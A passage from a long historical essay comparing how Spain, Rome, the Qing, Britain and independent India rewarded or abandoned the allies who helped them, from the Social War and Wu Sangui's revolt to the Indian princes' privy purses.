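Petitioners had good reason to exaggerate. The Huanca said their captains had killed the Inca general Quizquiz in the fighting at Jauja, but Quizquiz later led an army against Spaniards in Ecuador. The Tz'utujil told the king in 1571 that they alone had welcomed Alvarado in peace, but Alvarado's account and the Kaqchikel chronicle describe him defeating them in battle. Vallen (2019), in *Conquista, memoria y cultura material en la Nueva España*, argues more generally that competition for rewards shaped how people in New Spain remembered the conquest.

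Accounts of suffering need the same caution. In 1547 the veterans in Guatemala described themselves as exiles whom the Alvarados had dragged from home, but the file of 1573 presented them as noble partners in a shared victory. Both accounts could be partly true, because some lords volunteered and some ordinary soldiers had little choice.

One chronicler wrote that four or five thousand Cañari marched to relieve Lima, but their Spanish commander reported only 500 in his probanza of 1539. Moreno Yánez and Oberem prefer the lower number, because the commander stood to gain from a larger one and would surely have claimed it if he had led that many.

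### Did the allies become ordinary subjects?

Restall concludes that within a generation the Spaniards had conveniently forgotten how much they owed their Nahua allies and begun to treat them as just another group of Indians. His conclusion fits both the governor's 1565 order, which made the veterans of Ciudad Vieja pay the same tribute as the Maya they had helped to conquer, and the failure of Huejotzingo's appeal.

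But Ciudad Vieja later recovered part of what it had lost and kept it until the end of Spanish rule. Someone checking 25 or 30 years after the conquest would have missed this recovery. The town's people could pay for lawyers and for representatives at the Council of the Indies, and their first generation had influential Spanish friends. They were also probably cheap to satisfy. The lists in the second file named 209 conquerors and children of conquerors, and excusing them from some tribute would have cost the Crown much less than giving up the 14,800 pesos it wanted from Huejotzingo.

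In 1798 a colonist still described the people of Ciudad Vieja as a class distinct from other Indians and deserving special legal protection. They lost their privileges after the colonial period, which removed the main legal reason for being Mexicano. Their descendants no longer speak Nahuatl and regard themselves as *ladinos*, the Guatemalan term for people who do not identify as Indigenous.

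## What happened when allies with their own armies demanded their share?

The Tlaxcalans and the veterans of Ciudad Vieja could only petition, because Spain had little to fear from them by the time they asked. Other helpers kept armies strong enough to threaten the power they had helped. Rome's Italian allies went to war with Rome in 91 BC, and most of them had Roman citizenship within a few years. Wu Sangui, a Chinese general who had helped the Qing dynasty conquer China, revolted in 1673 when the emperor tried to move him out of the region he ruled, but his side had been completely defeated by 1681.

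### What Rome's allies gave and what they lacked

By the second century BC, Rome dominated Italy through separate treaties with Italian cities and peoples. These treaties generally guaranteed each ally's territory and self-government in return for soldiers to fight in Rome's wars. Allied troops outnumbered Romans in Rome's armies in 295 BC, and by 218 BC there were three allied soldiers for every two Romans.

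The allies received a share of the plunder and some land, and Rome protected their ruling families against popular revolts. But they could not vote on the wars they fought in, and they had little protection against Roman magistrates who mistreated them. In 133 BC a Roman commission began reclaiming public land for poor citizens, though Italians had been farming much of it for generations. Some of it had never been surveyed, so the commissioners could easily take fields that a treaty protected. The Senate curbed the commission in 129 BC after the allies complained.

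The fullest surviving account of the quarrel is Appian's *Civil Wars*, a history written in Greek in the second century AD. In 125 BC the consul Marcus Fulvius Flaccus proposed offering citizenship to the allies. According to *Civil Wars*, the Senate sent him off to command a war, and his year in office ended while he was away. The allied town of Fregellae revolted that year, and Rome destroyed it. In 122 BC Gaius Gracchus, a tribune (an official who could put laws to the people), proposed full citizenship for the Latins, the most privileged allies, and a vote for the rest. A consul warned citizens that the newcomers would crowd them out of assemblies and festivals, and the proposal failed. Gracchus and Flaccus both died in political violence a year later.

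Politicians who made these offers probably hoped that Italian landowners would stop obstructing the redistribution of land if they became citizens. But Romans were growing more hostile to Italian claims, and a law of 95 BC set up a court to investigate Italians who were passing as citizens. In 91 BC another tribune, Marcus Livius Drusus, promised the allies a new citizenship law. It never passed, and an assassin killed him that autumn.

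Rome had never promised the allies citizenship. Their treaties did not provide for it. They had the word of a few politicians and a long record of service that they thought had earned it.

### The war and the laws of 90 and 89 BC

According to Appian, the allies formed a secret league and exchanged hostages after Drusus died. A Roman agent saw one of the hostages leaving Asculum, a town in east-central Italy. The Roman governor hurried there and threatened the townspeople during a festival, and they killed him and every other Roman in the town. The rebels then sent envoys to Rome to complain that they had helped build the empire but could not become citizens. The Senate replied that it would receive envoys only if the Italians repented.

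The Marsi, the Samnites and about ten other peoples joined the revolt. They set up a capital at Corfinium with a government much like Rome's, with a senate of 500 members, two consuls and twelve praetors. Appian puts their common army at about 100,000, not counting the soldiers guarding each town, and says that Rome sent out an equal force, including allies who had stayed loyal. Modern estimates are higher, with about 130,000 rebels and 175,000 on the Roman side. A Roman consul died fighting the rebels in 90 BC, and another in 89.

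In 90 BC the consul Lucius Julius Caesar, a relative of the later dictator, carried a law that offered citizenship to every allied community that had not revolted. It seems to have also covered communities that quickly laid down their arms. Each community could choose whether to accept. Another law that year let commanders give citizenship to soldiers for bravery.

Former rebels became Roman citizens in the few years after 89 BC, but it is hard to say which law admitted them. Historians have usually credited the *lex Plautia Papiria*, which two tribunes carried in 89 BC, but the evidence is thin. Cicero, who described the law in a court speech, mentioned only people who were on the register of an allied town but lived elsewhere in Italy. Another law of 89 BC gave communities north of the River Po the lesser status of Latins, as a reward for taking Rome's side.

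These offers weakened support for the rebels, and most of the fighting was over by 88 BC. The first Italians to benefit were those who had not joined the revolt, but they owed their citizenship to the rebels, because Rome had rejected every such proposal for 34 years and then accepted one within about a year after the war began.

### A vote that counted

Roman citizens voted in 35 districts called tribes, and each tribe cast one vote regardless of its size. Rome at first planned to put the new citizens into a few new tribes of their own. Ancient writers disagree on whether there would be eight or ten. With eight, the Italians would have had 8 votes out of 43, less than a fifth, although they probably outnumbered the old citizens.

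In 88 BC the tribune Publius Sulpicius Rufus carried a law that spread the new Italian citizens across all 35 tribes. He also took the command of a war in the east away from the consul Sulla, who marched on Rome with his army and cancelled Sulpicius's laws. In 87 BC another consul, Cinna, took up the Italians' cause. His colleague Octavius drove him out of Rome, but Cinna recruited soldiers in the Italian towns and captured the city before the end of the year. The new citizens then gained places in all the tribes. When Sulla came back from the east in 83 BC, he needed support in Italy for another civil war, and promised to leave the new citizens' rights alone.

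The Italians gained an equal vote because two Roman factions were competing for their soldiers. Without that competition, they might have been left with citizenship and very little say.

The census of 115 BC counted 394,336 citizens, which in practice meant adult men. The next surviving figure, for 86 BC, is only 463,000. Officials may have registered few of the new citizens by then, though some historians suspect that the true figure was 963,000 and a copyist miswrote it. The census of 70 BC counted about 910,000, more than twice the total of 115 BC.

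Some Samnites were still under arms in 87 BC. The Senate refused the terms they wanted, but Cinna's side accepted them, and the Samnites went on fighting for that faction after his death. In November 82 BC they almost reached Rome before Sulla beat them outside the Colline Gate. He then had thousands of prisoners killed, most of them Samnites, close to where he was addressing the Senate. Ancient figures for the dead range from about 3,000 to 8,000. The Samnites had won good terms by holding out longer than any other Italians, but those terms depended on a Roman faction that lost the civil war.

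### Did the allies want citizenship or independence?

Appian thought that the allies wanted citizenship and revolted when they saw no other way to get it. He was writing more than two centuries later, when people all over the empire valued Roman citizenship, and he may have assumed that earlier Italians valued it just as much. We can't check his explanation against a rebel account because, according to TheCollector's *The Social War (91-87 BCE)*, the rebels left coins but no written account. One famous coin shows the Italian bull goring the Roman wolf.

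The historian Henrik Mouritsen argued in 1998 that the allies rebelled to end Roman domination. Before the war, a person could not be a citizen of two states, so accepting Roman citizenship would have meant giving up one's own. Mouritsen thought the real grievance was land. In his reconstruction, Drusus carried a law that distributed more public land, Rome began seizing Italian fields, and Drusus offered citizenship only afterwards, to try to calm the allies. He also pointed out that it was the Latins who had been agitating for citizenship, and nearly all the Latin towns stayed loyal.

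Cicero's evidence supports both sides. Cicero, who served in the war as a teenager, later said the allies had wanted to be admitted to Roman citizenship, not to take it from the Romans. But he recalled that many people in Heraclea and Naples preferred their old treaties when Rome offered them citizenship.

The offer of citizenship quickly weakened the revolt, which suggests that many Italians were willing to settle for it. This does not prove that they had gone to war to get it, because Rome was also winning battles by then. Edward Bispham, a more recent historian, argues that citizenship and independence were two ways to gain equality and freedom, inside or outside the Roman system. His reading also allows for differences among the allies. Rich Italians stood to gain most from access to Roman politics, while poorer ones probably cared more about how magistrates treated them. If Bispham is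 right, Rome could end the war without giving up very much because it could offer something many rebels would accept in place of what they had first asked for.

### The general who opened the pass

In April 1644 a rebel army under Li Zicheng captured Beijing, and the Ming emperor killed himself. Wu Sangui commanded a large Ming army guarding the north-eastern frontier against the Manchus, who had already founded the Qing dynasty beyond the Great Wall. Li held Wu's father hostage and demanded that Wu surrender. Wu turned to the Manchus and let their army through the Wall at Shanhai Pass. According to a traditional story, he was ready to surrender to Li until he heard that Li's side had seized his favourite concubine.

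Haenisch (1913), in *Bruchstücke aus der Geschichte Chinas unter der Mandschu-Dynastie*, gave a less romantic explanation. Wu had fought the Manchus for years and must have known they wanted to conquer China. He also knew that both sides would want his army, so he could expect a princely reward from whichever he joined. Haenisch thought the Manchus would probably have invaded even without his invitation.

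The Qing made Wu a prince with the title "Pacifier of the West", and his son married a princess. Wu spent the following years conquering Shaanxi, Sichuan and Yunnan for the Qing. Zhu Youlang, the last Ming claimant to the throne, had fled to Burma, where Wu captured him in the winter of 1661–62. One Qing biography says that Zhu died in captivity, but most accounts say that Wu had him and his son strangled. The emperor raised Wu to the highest rank of prince.

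Wu governed Yunnan, in the far south-west, and the neighbouring province of Guizhou. Haenisch's work is mainly a translation from the nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan, who listed Wu's powers. The ministries in Beijing could not question his appointments or delay his funds, and officials he had chosen held posts all over the empire. He moved into the palace of the claimant he had captured, and enlarged it. He taxed trade, opened mines and mints, and bought several thousand horses a year through Tibet.

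Wei Yuan also wrote that Wu sent Beijing false reports that Mongols had raided and that he had driven them off, so that the court would think it needed him. Wei Yuan was a Qing subject describing a famous traitor, so this may be slander. But the trick would have made sense, because Wu had already destroyed the Ming claimant, who was the main reason for keeping a large army in Yunnan.

### What three princes cost

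Two other Ming defectors had founded similar princedoms. Shang Kexi ruled Guangdong and the Geng family ruled Fujian, both on the southern coast. According to Wei Yuan, each had 6,000 to 7,000 regular troops and 20,000 recruits. Wu had 12,000 regulars and several tens of thousands of recruits.

In 1660 ministers calculated that salaries and soldiers' pay in Yunnan came to more than nine million taels of silver a year (a tael is a little over an ounce). They proposed disbanding 20,000 of the 50,000 Chinese troops there. Wu replied that the border was still too unsettled, then added more soldiers from his recent campaigns. The bill for all three princes soon passed twenty million taels a year, and auditors found that half the treasury had gone to the princes.

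The Qing do not seem to have promised that the princes could keep their regions forever. *Rebellion of the Three Feudatories* (Larson 2022) describes these as lands the generals had been "allowed to administer". But Wu expected the Qing to let his family keep Yunnan, and he had some reason to. The Mu family had governed it for generations under the Ming, and the Qing court had let the Geng princedom pass from father to son twice, most recently in 1671.

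### The order of 1673

In the spring of 1673 Shang Kexi, who was old and ill, asked to retire to the north-east and leave Guangdong to his son. The court ordered him to disband his entire army. Wu and Geng Jingzhong, the third of the Geng princes, became nervous and asked to withdraw as well, to find out what the emperor intended.

The Kangxi emperor was nineteen. Most of his advisers wanted to leave Wu where he was, arguing that the peoples of the south-west were restless and that replacing his army with Manchu troops would be expensive. *Three Impeachments*, a study of Kangxi's court, suggests that fear of these little-known peoples was a convenient way to express opposition to the plan. The emperor sided with a few younger ministers who supported removal, and ordered the princes to resettle beyond Shanhai Pass, which Wu had opened to the Manchus 29 years earlier.

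Kangxi thought the princes' armies had grown too strong for the good of the state, and he trusted that the princes would not rebel while Wu's son and Geng's brothers were living in Beijing. At the end of the war he recalled that several ministers had supported the withdrawal, but "no one said that in withdrawal Wu Sangui would certainly rebel". He had an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but the historian Liu Fengyun also suggests that the court may not have expected a revolt, because it sent officials to arrange the move only days after deciding on it.

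Wu received these officials politely and kept postponing his departure, then set it for the twenty-fourth day of the eleventh month. Three days before that date, on 28 December 1673, he killed the governor of Yunnan and announced a new dynasty. The Qing made Chinese men shave the front of the head, and Wu ordered his subjects to let their hair grow as they had under the Ming. Wei Yuan thought that Wu would have preferred to claim the Ming throne, but could hardly do so after hunting down its last claimant.

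Later Chinese nationalists portrayed Wu as a patriot who had spent his years in Yunnan secretly preparing to free the country. Haenisch found this hard to believe, because a man with such a plan would not have waited until he was so old that he might die at any moment. More likely, Wu wanted to found a ruling family in the south-west and fought only when the emperor was about to prevent it.

Anyone who had checked on Wu 25 years after he joined the Qing would have found one of the best-rewarded collaborators in history.

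### The revolt and its defeat

Many provincial commanders were Wu's old followers, and within months he or his supporters held Guizhou, Hunan, Sichuan and much of Guangxi. Geng joined him in 1674 and Shang Kexi's son, Shang Zhixin, in 1676. The fighting eventually reached twelve provinces. Some officials wanted to execute the ministers who had recommended the removal, but Kangxi refused. According to *Three Impeachments*, the finance minister had pledged that the treasury could pay for the war and reportedly worked himself to death trying to fund it.

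Wu then stopped, though he might have marched on Beijing. He proposed dividing China at the Yangtze River, with the Dalai Lama as intermediary, but the emperor refused. Geng surrendered in 1676 and Shang soon afterwards. Wu declared himself emperor in 1678 and died that year. His grandson retreated to Yunnan and killed himself in December 1681, as Qing armies took Kunming. The historian Jonathan Spence, as summarised by the wiki Samurai Archives, attributes the defeat partly to Wu's hesitation and the three princes' failure to work together.

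When Geng and Shang surrendered, the court gave them back their princely titles, and Geng promised to fight the other rebels. But they became much less useful to the court as Wu's armies collapsed. The court forced Shang to kill himself in 1680 and later executed Geng. One of Geng's brothers, who had stayed in Beijing throughout the revolt, died of natural causes in 1687.

### Defectors who had no province

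Most Chinese who joined the Qing had no region of their own to lose. *The Early-Qing Discourse on Loyalty* (Chan 2000) cites a seventeenth-century historian's estimate that about twenty officials in Beijing killed themselves when Li Zicheng took the city, while some four thousand surrendered to him. Over the next two decades, the great majority of the educated elite accepted the Qing. The Manchus could hardly have governed China without them, so there were plenty of offices to fill. Even many Ming loyalists who refused to serve did not object when their descendants took the civil service examinations.

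Hong Chengchou, the most prominent of these defectors, had held high office under the Ming. The Qing put him in charge of five provinces during the conquest of the south, with the future princes under his authority. He recommended giving Yunnan to Wu. Hong's own command had been larger than Wu's, but he gave it up once the south was secure and led the field army back to Beijing.

Ordinary soldiers stayed with the Qing as well. The dynasty's Chinese troops, the Green Standard Army, fought better against Wu than the Manchus did, and Chinese generals recaptured Sichuan. One estimate puts the Green Standard Army at 400,000 men, alongside at least 150,000 from the banners, the hereditary military units in which the Manchus served. Wu therefore lost largely to other Chinese who had sided with the Qing, as he had in 1644. Some of his own followers could still change sides again. Lin Xingzhu, one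 of his former generals, helped lead a Qing attack on a Russian fort in the 1680s.

These men kept their careers, but a later emperor took away some of their honour. *On the Selection Criteria of the Qianlong Biographies of Twice-Serving Ministers* (Chan, 2013) describes how Kangxi's grandson, the Qianlong emperor, ordered a collection of biographies in 1777 to condemn former Ming officials who had worked for the early Qing. In 1791 he had the compilers remove men who had passed the Ming examinations but never held a Ming post, presumably because they had never owed the Ming an official's loyalty.

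Haenisch's list of sources includes this collection and a smaller one about officials who had submitted to the Qing and then rebelled. Wu was in the smaller one, while Shang Kexi, who had not joined the revolt, was in the first, so the court still distinguished between them. Hong appeared among the twice-serving ministers, although he had won much of southern China for the Qing. Wang (1992), in *The Concept of Loyalty In Early Ch'ing official Histories*, uses his case to show how Chinese historians could distort or ignore what a man had done if they judged him disloyal.

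By 1777 the Qing had ruled from Beijing for more than 130 years and no longer needed to attract defectors from the Ming. It had more use for officials who believed they should never change sides. The men in the collection had died long before, so the condemnation harmed only their reputations.

### Why Rome gave way and the Qing did not

The main differences between these two cases were whether the victor could replace its ally's soldiers and whether it still needed them. Rome had been drawing half or more of its soldiers from the people who were now in revolt or might join it. It could not replace them, and it needed them again almost at once for the war in the east, which Sulla and his rivals were fighting to command. The Qing could raise several times as many men as Wu. Their conquest of the mainland was also complete, so his army had become a great expense with little left to do.

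The rewards also differed in whether the ally kept its army. An Italian town that accepted citizenship no longer had a separate army, because its men now served in the Roman legions, so the concession removed much of the threat that had produced it. Wu's reward was an army and the provinces that supported it, so he remained just as able to overthrow the Qing however long they paid him. Kangxi might have offered him a rich retirement, but Wu would have had to give up his soldiers first and then trust a court that could do as it liked with him.

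Kangxi tried to split the rebels, much as Rome had done. As soon as he heard of Wu's revolt, he sent word to the other two princes that they could keep their posts. Both eventually rebelled anyway. They had just watched the court decide to remove them, and could guess that it would do so again after defeating Wu. Roman citizenship was probably easier to trust, because hundreds of thousands of people held it, and taking it back would have meant fighting most of Italy again. Even so, Sulla had to reassure the Italians in 83 BC that he would not try to take it away.

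Kangxi may have been too impatient. Wu was about 61 in 1673 and had less than five years to live. Waiting might have avoided the war, but Wu's son or grandson would have expected to inherit Yunnan, and the court would have faced the same choice with an heir who had done less for the dynasty.

The Qing continued to reward leaders who surrendered with their armies, but stopped leaving them in control of territory. In 1683 Zheng Keshuang, whose family had held out against the dynasty on Taiwan for two decades, surrendered the island. Kangxi made him a duke and took him and his soldiers into the banners, but did not give him a province.

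## What did loyalty to Britain buy the Indian princes?

Unlike the Qing after Wu Sangui's revolt, the British in India left their helpers in charge of territory. For almost ninety years they kept several hundred allied rulers on their thrones, while controlling their foreign relations and limiting their armies. But the East India Company, the trading corporation that conquered much of India, had been a much less reliable ally before the Crown replaced it in 1858.

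### Mir Jafar and the Company

In 1757 the Company was in conflict with Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal. Its commander, Robert Clive, made a secret treaty with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior generals. At Plassey on 23 June, Clive had about 3,100 men against roughly 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept his large part of the Bengal army out of the fighting. Mir Jafar was nawab by 2 July.

In return for his throne, Mir Jafar owed the Company 10 million rupees for its losses in Calcutta, on top of large gifts to Clive and other officers. He fell behind on the payments and approached the Dutch as a possible counterweight to the British. The British defeated the Dutch and, in 1760, replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave them three districts. Mir Qasim proved too independent and went to war with them in 1763, so they put Mir Jafar back. He died in February 1765, and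 a son of about 18 succeeded him. That year the Company obtained the right to collect Bengal's revenue and began paying the nawab an allowance of about 5.4 million rupees a year, which it had cut to 1.6 million by 1772.

The Company could easily discard Mir Jafar because it could always find another member of his family who wanted the throne. Omichund, a Calcutta merchant who had carried messages for the plotters, did even worse. He demanded a share of the nawab's treasure for keeping quiet, and Clive showed him a fake copy of the treaty that included this reward, though the real treaty left it out.

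### Loyal states that the Company annexed

The Company made treaties with many other rulers, who usually paid for Company troops on their territory and gave up dealing independently with foreign powers. The troops protected a ruler from his neighbours and from his own subjects. But if he fell behind with the payments, the Company could demand land instead. Hyderabad, the largest of these states, had to hand over the administration of its province of Berar in 1853.

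Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, found another way to take land from allies. Many Hindus believed that a man needed a son to perform his funeral rites, and a ruler without one would normally adopt an heir. Under what became known as the doctrine of lapse, the Company could refuse to recognise the adopted heir of a dependent ruler and annex his state. It did this in Satara in 1848, and later in Jhansi and Nagpur. The Company had itself created the Satara kingdom in 1818. J. P. Willoughby, a member of the Bombay government, argued in a paper that this had been "an act of spontaneous liberality". By this reasoning, an ally's throne was a gift that the Company could decline to renew. Dalhousie admired the paper so much that he called it the textbook on adoption.

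The rulers of Oudh, in northern India, had plenty of heirs, and they had obeyed the Company for decades and lent it money. Dalhousie annexed the state anyway in 1856, arguing that its king governed badly. A prince could now do everything the British asked and still lose his state because he had no son or because British officials disapproved of his government.

### The rebellion of 1857

The Company's Indian soldiers at Meerut mutinied in May 1857, and the revolt spread across northern India. Oudh and Jhansi, which Dalhousie had recently annexed, became two of its main centres. Most of the remaining princes helped the British or stayed neutral.

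Narinder Singh, the maharaja of Patiala, guarded the road between Punjab and Delhi and supplied soldiers and money, which helped the British besiege Delhi. Hyderabad's ruler, the Nizam, and his minister Salar Jung helped defeat an attack on the British Residency and kept the revolt from spreading south. Jayaji Rao Sindhia of Gwalior paid for a force commanded by British officers. It joined the mutiny, but he kept it idle for several months. When rebel leaders arrived in June 1858, most of his own army deserted him and he fled to Agra. The British recaptured Gwalior and restored him within weeks.

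The governor-general, Lord Canning, called the loyal states "breakwaters to the storm". Their rulers don't seem to have negotiated a reward beforehand, and they had their own reasons to oppose the rebels. Patiala's Sikh rulers had little wish to see a Mughal emperor return to power, and Sindhia would have lost standing if the rebels had revived the old Maratha confederacy under its former leading family.

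### What the Crown promised

The Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858. On 1 November, at Allahabad, Canning published Queen Victoria's proclamation to the princes, chiefs and people of India. She told the princes that their treaties with the Company would be "scrupulously maintained", and that she wanted no more territory. A copy of the proclamation is in Qatar Digital Library's *Vol 261 Squadron and Miscellaneous*.

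Canning then addressed the princes' worst fear by issuing well over a hundred written guarantees, called *sanads*, most of them in 1862. They promised Hindu rulers that the government would recognise adopted heirs, and Muslim rulers that it would accept any succession valid under Islamic law. The guarantee held as long as the family stayed loyal to the Crown and kept its treaties.

The British also gave out land and honours. Patiala received territory that had belonged to the nawab of Jhajjar, whom the British had hanged for supporting the rebels. The ruler of Kapurthala, a smaller Sikh state, got large estates in Oudh, though only as a landlord. Sindhia received more land and permission to keep more soldiers, but British troops stayed in his fortress at Gwalior until 1886. The British returned two districts to Hyderabad and cancelled its debt of 5 million rupees, but they kept Berar, which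 the Nizam wanted most.

Mysore, in the south, is the best evidence that the Crown meant what it had promised. The British had taken over its administration in 1831 because they thought its maharaja was incompetent. In 1881 they gave the state back to his adopted son, whose claim Dalhousie would probably have rejected.

### Secure dynasties, supervised rulers

Under indirect rule, a prince usually had a British representative at his court, called a resident or political agent, whose advice could be dangerous to ignore. The prince could not make war or conduct foreign relations. *The Native States of India* also lists much more intrusive restrictions. For instance, the maharaja of Kashmir could not change his borders without British agreement, and an 1862 treaty temporarily limited what the ruler of Kolhapur could do with land in his own state.

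The settlement protected dynasties much better than individual rulers, whom the British still removed. In 1875 they deposed Malhar Rao of Baroda after accusations that he had tried to poison the British resident. But they then gave the throne to a boy the royal family had adopted, whereas Dalhousie might have annexed the state.

Few princes could enforce a treaty against the British, and some found that its wording gave them little protection. When the Nizam again asked for Berar, the viceroy, Lord Reading, replied in 1926 that no Indian ruler could "justifiably claim to negotiate with the British Government on an equal footing". In 1929 a British committee offered the princes more reassurance, advising the government not to transfer its relationship with them to a government answerable to an Indian legislature unless they agreed.

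### The treaties lapse

Britain followed that advice in 1947, but left the princes without a protector. The Indian Independence Act ended British supremacy over the states, and Britain's treaties with them, on 15 August. The princes could then legally join India, join Pakistan or stay independent. But Britain would not accept the states as separate dominions, and the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, urged the princes to join one of the new countries before independence.

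Pre-partition India had 565 officially recognised princely states, which contained about 40% of its land and 23% of its people. Counts vary, and the Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993) gives about 554 for the states that became part of independent India.

At first India asked for little. *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India* (Justice J. C. Shah and ten other judges, 1970) reviews Gwalior's agreements. On 15 August 1947 its maharaja, a descendant of the man who had fled to Agra, gave India control of only defence, foreign affairs and communications, and kept his sovereignty over everything else. In April 1948 he signed a covenant merging Gwalior with neighbouring states, and he had to hand over its administration by 1 July, less than a year after the first agreement had reserved his sovereignty.

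The same thing happened across the country. India merged 216 states into neighboring provinces and combined 310 into six unions, leaving fourteen administrative units where there had been 554 states. The covenants took away the princes' remaining armies. For instance, eight rulers in Punjab signed a covenant that turned their military forces into those of the new union.

Hyderabad refused to join India. Its Nizam was officially the "Faithful Ally of the British Government", but Britain did nothing when the Indian army invaded in September 1948 and defeated his forces within five days. A mission sent by the Indian government later estimated that at least 27,000 people died during the invasion and the violence that followed, most of them Muslims. The Nizam kept his title and received a pension.

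### The privy purses

In return for giving up power, the rulers received annual payments known as privy purses. According to the Supreme Court of India (2019), the nawab of Rampur was to receive 700,000 rupees a year free of tax, while one minor chief got 192 rupees. The covenants also guaranteed the rulers' private property, personal privileges and titles, and the succession of their heirs. But Gwalior's covenant set the payment for the maharaja alone and left the government to decide later what his successors would receive.

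The purses totaled about 58 million rupees a year. V. P. Menon, the official who negotiated many of the mergers, thought this was insignificant compared with what the rulers had lost. He pointed out that the states' cash balances were 770 million rupees, enough to pay the purses for about thirteen years.

In October 1949, Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible for the states, defended the payments before the assembly writing India's constitution. He said the rulers had done their part by handing over power, and that failing to pay them would be "a breach of faith". He also claimed that nothing had compelled them to merge their states. This was hard to reconcile with India's invasion of Hyderabad thirteen months earlier, but Patel was trying to persuade the assembly that it owed the princes something.

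The assembly wrote the guarantee into the constitution. Article 291 made the privy purses a charge on central government revenue, free of income tax, and Article 362 required legislatures and governments to respect the rulers' privileges. But Article 363 barred courts from hearing disputes over the covenants, so it was doubtful that the princes could enforce the guarantee.

### How India stopped paying

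By the late 1960s the ruling Congress party wanted to abolish the purses, which looked odd in a poor democracy. A number of former rulers had also gone into politics against Congress. In 1968 a supporter of abolition in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, cited a former chief justice who had criticised the princes' privileges in a judgment. When the government introduced its bill in May 1970, P. K. Deo, a member from Kalahandi who received a purse, told the Lok Sabha that he had a duty to oppose it because he had signed one of the original agreements. Another member asked whether a beneficiary should be allowed to object, and the Speaker replied that Deo had every right to speak.

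The lower house passed the amendment in early September 1970, but on 5 September it fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. A few hours later the president signed orders, dated the following day, that withdrew recognition from every ruler in India, and their purses stopped at once.

Several princes went to the Supreme Court. The government's lawyers argued that a purse was a political pension and that recognition as a ruler was a "gift of the President". They also claimed that India had inherited Britain's supremacy over the states. Willoughby had made much the same argument about Satara, but this time it failed. On 15 December the court struck down the order by nine votes to two. Shah, writing for seven judges, held that British supremacy had ended in 1947 and that the president's power to recognise rulers did not allow him to abolish them all. Justice G.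 K. Mitter, who dissented, agreed that the order was unjustified but thought Article 363 prevented the court from intervening.

The Rajya Sabha's *Supreme Court's Judgment on Presidential Order re derecognition of Princes* (1970) records that a member of the upper house asked that day whether the government would try again for a two-thirds majority or dissolve the lower house. The government did both. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, called an early election and won it by a landslide in March 1971, and the Twenty-sixth Amendment became law on 28 December. It ended the recognition of rulers and abolished the purses and any claim to them.

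The constitutional guarantee had delayed abolition by little more than a year. It worked only while more than a third of one chamber supported the princes, who no longer had soldiers or territory to deter the government. The co-ruler of Kurundwad, a small state in western India, and the heir of Mysore both challenged the amendment, relying on Patel's speech. In 1993 the Supreme Court of India upheld it, saying that a moral obligation could not be converted into a legal one.

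### What the families kept

The amendment did not take the princes' private property, and their families are still in court over it. Brigadier Sukhjit Singh of Kapurthala, who received 270,000 rupees a year until 1971, spent decades fighting his estranged wife and their children over possessions that included a chateau in the hills and jewellery in a Paris bank. He argued that everything had passed to him alone as the eldest son. In *Tikka Shatrujit Singh and Others v. Sukjit Singh and Another*, Justice Pankaj Mithal (2026) wrote that signing the covenant had made the brigadier's grandfather an ordinary citizen. The covenant guaranteed the customary succession to the throne, but not to private property.

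Three months later the Karnataka High Court upheld a law that allows some estates to pass to a single heir under a ruler's covenant. The court found that abolishing the privy purses had not changed this (Gangajaliwale, 2026, *26th Constitutional Amendment Abolishing Privy Purses Doesn't Alter Succession Law*).

Claims against the state have had mixed results. In November 2026 the Rajasthan High Court dismissed government appeals and upheld the former Jaipur royal family's ownership of Rajmahal Palace, now a luxury hotel. The judge stressed the importance of covenants in deciding who owned such property, according to IANS's *Rajasthan HC upholds former royal family's ownership of Rajmahal Palace in Jaipur* (2026). But the same court had earlier refused to hear the family's claim to Jaipur's old Town Hall, because Article 363 bars courts from hearing disputes over covenants, according to ThePrint.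 The family appealed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court asked the state government to respond, according to The Statesman's *Jaipur royal family moves SC for return of Town Hall*.

### Betrayed or generously paid?

The princes who felt betrayed by Britain had a fair complaint. Victoria had promised to maintain their treaties, and her great-grandson's government cancelled them all without the princes' consent. But it is hard to see how Britain could have kept those promises after leaving, since many states were tiny and most of them were surrounded by Indian territory. The princes' complaint against independent India is stronger, because India made a new promise, got everything it had asked for, and stopped paying 22 years after its constitution came into force.

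Even so, few collaborators have done as well. The heirs of the rulers who helped Britain in 1857 still held their thrones in 1947, so the reward clearly lasted. Rulers who joined the rebels lost their states, and some lost their lives.

Their subjects paid for much of this. Patel said that many rulers could have gone on spending their states' revenue without restriction if they had stayed out of India. The judges of 1993 described government in most of the states as "both personal and primitive", though they thought Mysore, Baroda, Travancore and Cochin compared well with neighbouring provinces and were ahead of them in some respects. People in the British provinces also paid taxes to rulers they could not dismiss, so it is hard to say how much worse off the princes' subjects were. But a prince had less reason to govern well when British troops could protect him from a revolt.

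How generous the purses look also depends on what the princes' subjects wanted. Patel called the purses a small price for a bloodless revolution, which assumes the princes could have refused to merge their states. S. Mohan, one of the 1993 judges, thought the states had merged because their people wanted to be equal citizens of an independent India. If he was right, the princes had much less to bargain with in 1948 than Patel told the assembly.

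## What did the peace treaties of 1783 and 1814 leave Britain's Native American allies?

When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, at the end of the American Revolution, it left the Native nations that had fought on its side out of the treaty. The treaty that Britain and the United States made in 1814 mentioned Britain's Native allies, but they gained very little from it.

### Why they fought beside Britain

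Most of these nations fought to keep their land. According to *Indians and the American Revolution*, a series of boundaries from Lake Ontario to Florida separated the colonists from the peoples of the interior between 1763 and 1775. Colonists kept crossing these lines, and British officials had not managed to stop them, but an independent government of colonists seemed likely to be much worse.

The Mohawks belonged to the Six Nations, a confederacy in what is now New York State, also known as the Iroquois or Haudenosaunee. In 1775 the Mohawk leader Joseph Brant went to London to complain about land his people had lost, and ministers assured him that they would deal with it once the rebellion was over. In 1779 Frederick Haldimand, the governor of Quebec, promised the Mohawks that the Crown would pay to restore the villages they had lost in the war.

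Britain also gave older or vaguer assurances. In *1783 Joseph Brant message to Governor Frederick Haldimand of Quebec*, Brant recalled that Britain renewed its promise to defend his people's "lands and possessions against any encroachment whatsoever" after they had helped to conquer Canada. At Detroit and Niagara, British officers supplied war parties and repeatedly told them that the king would win.

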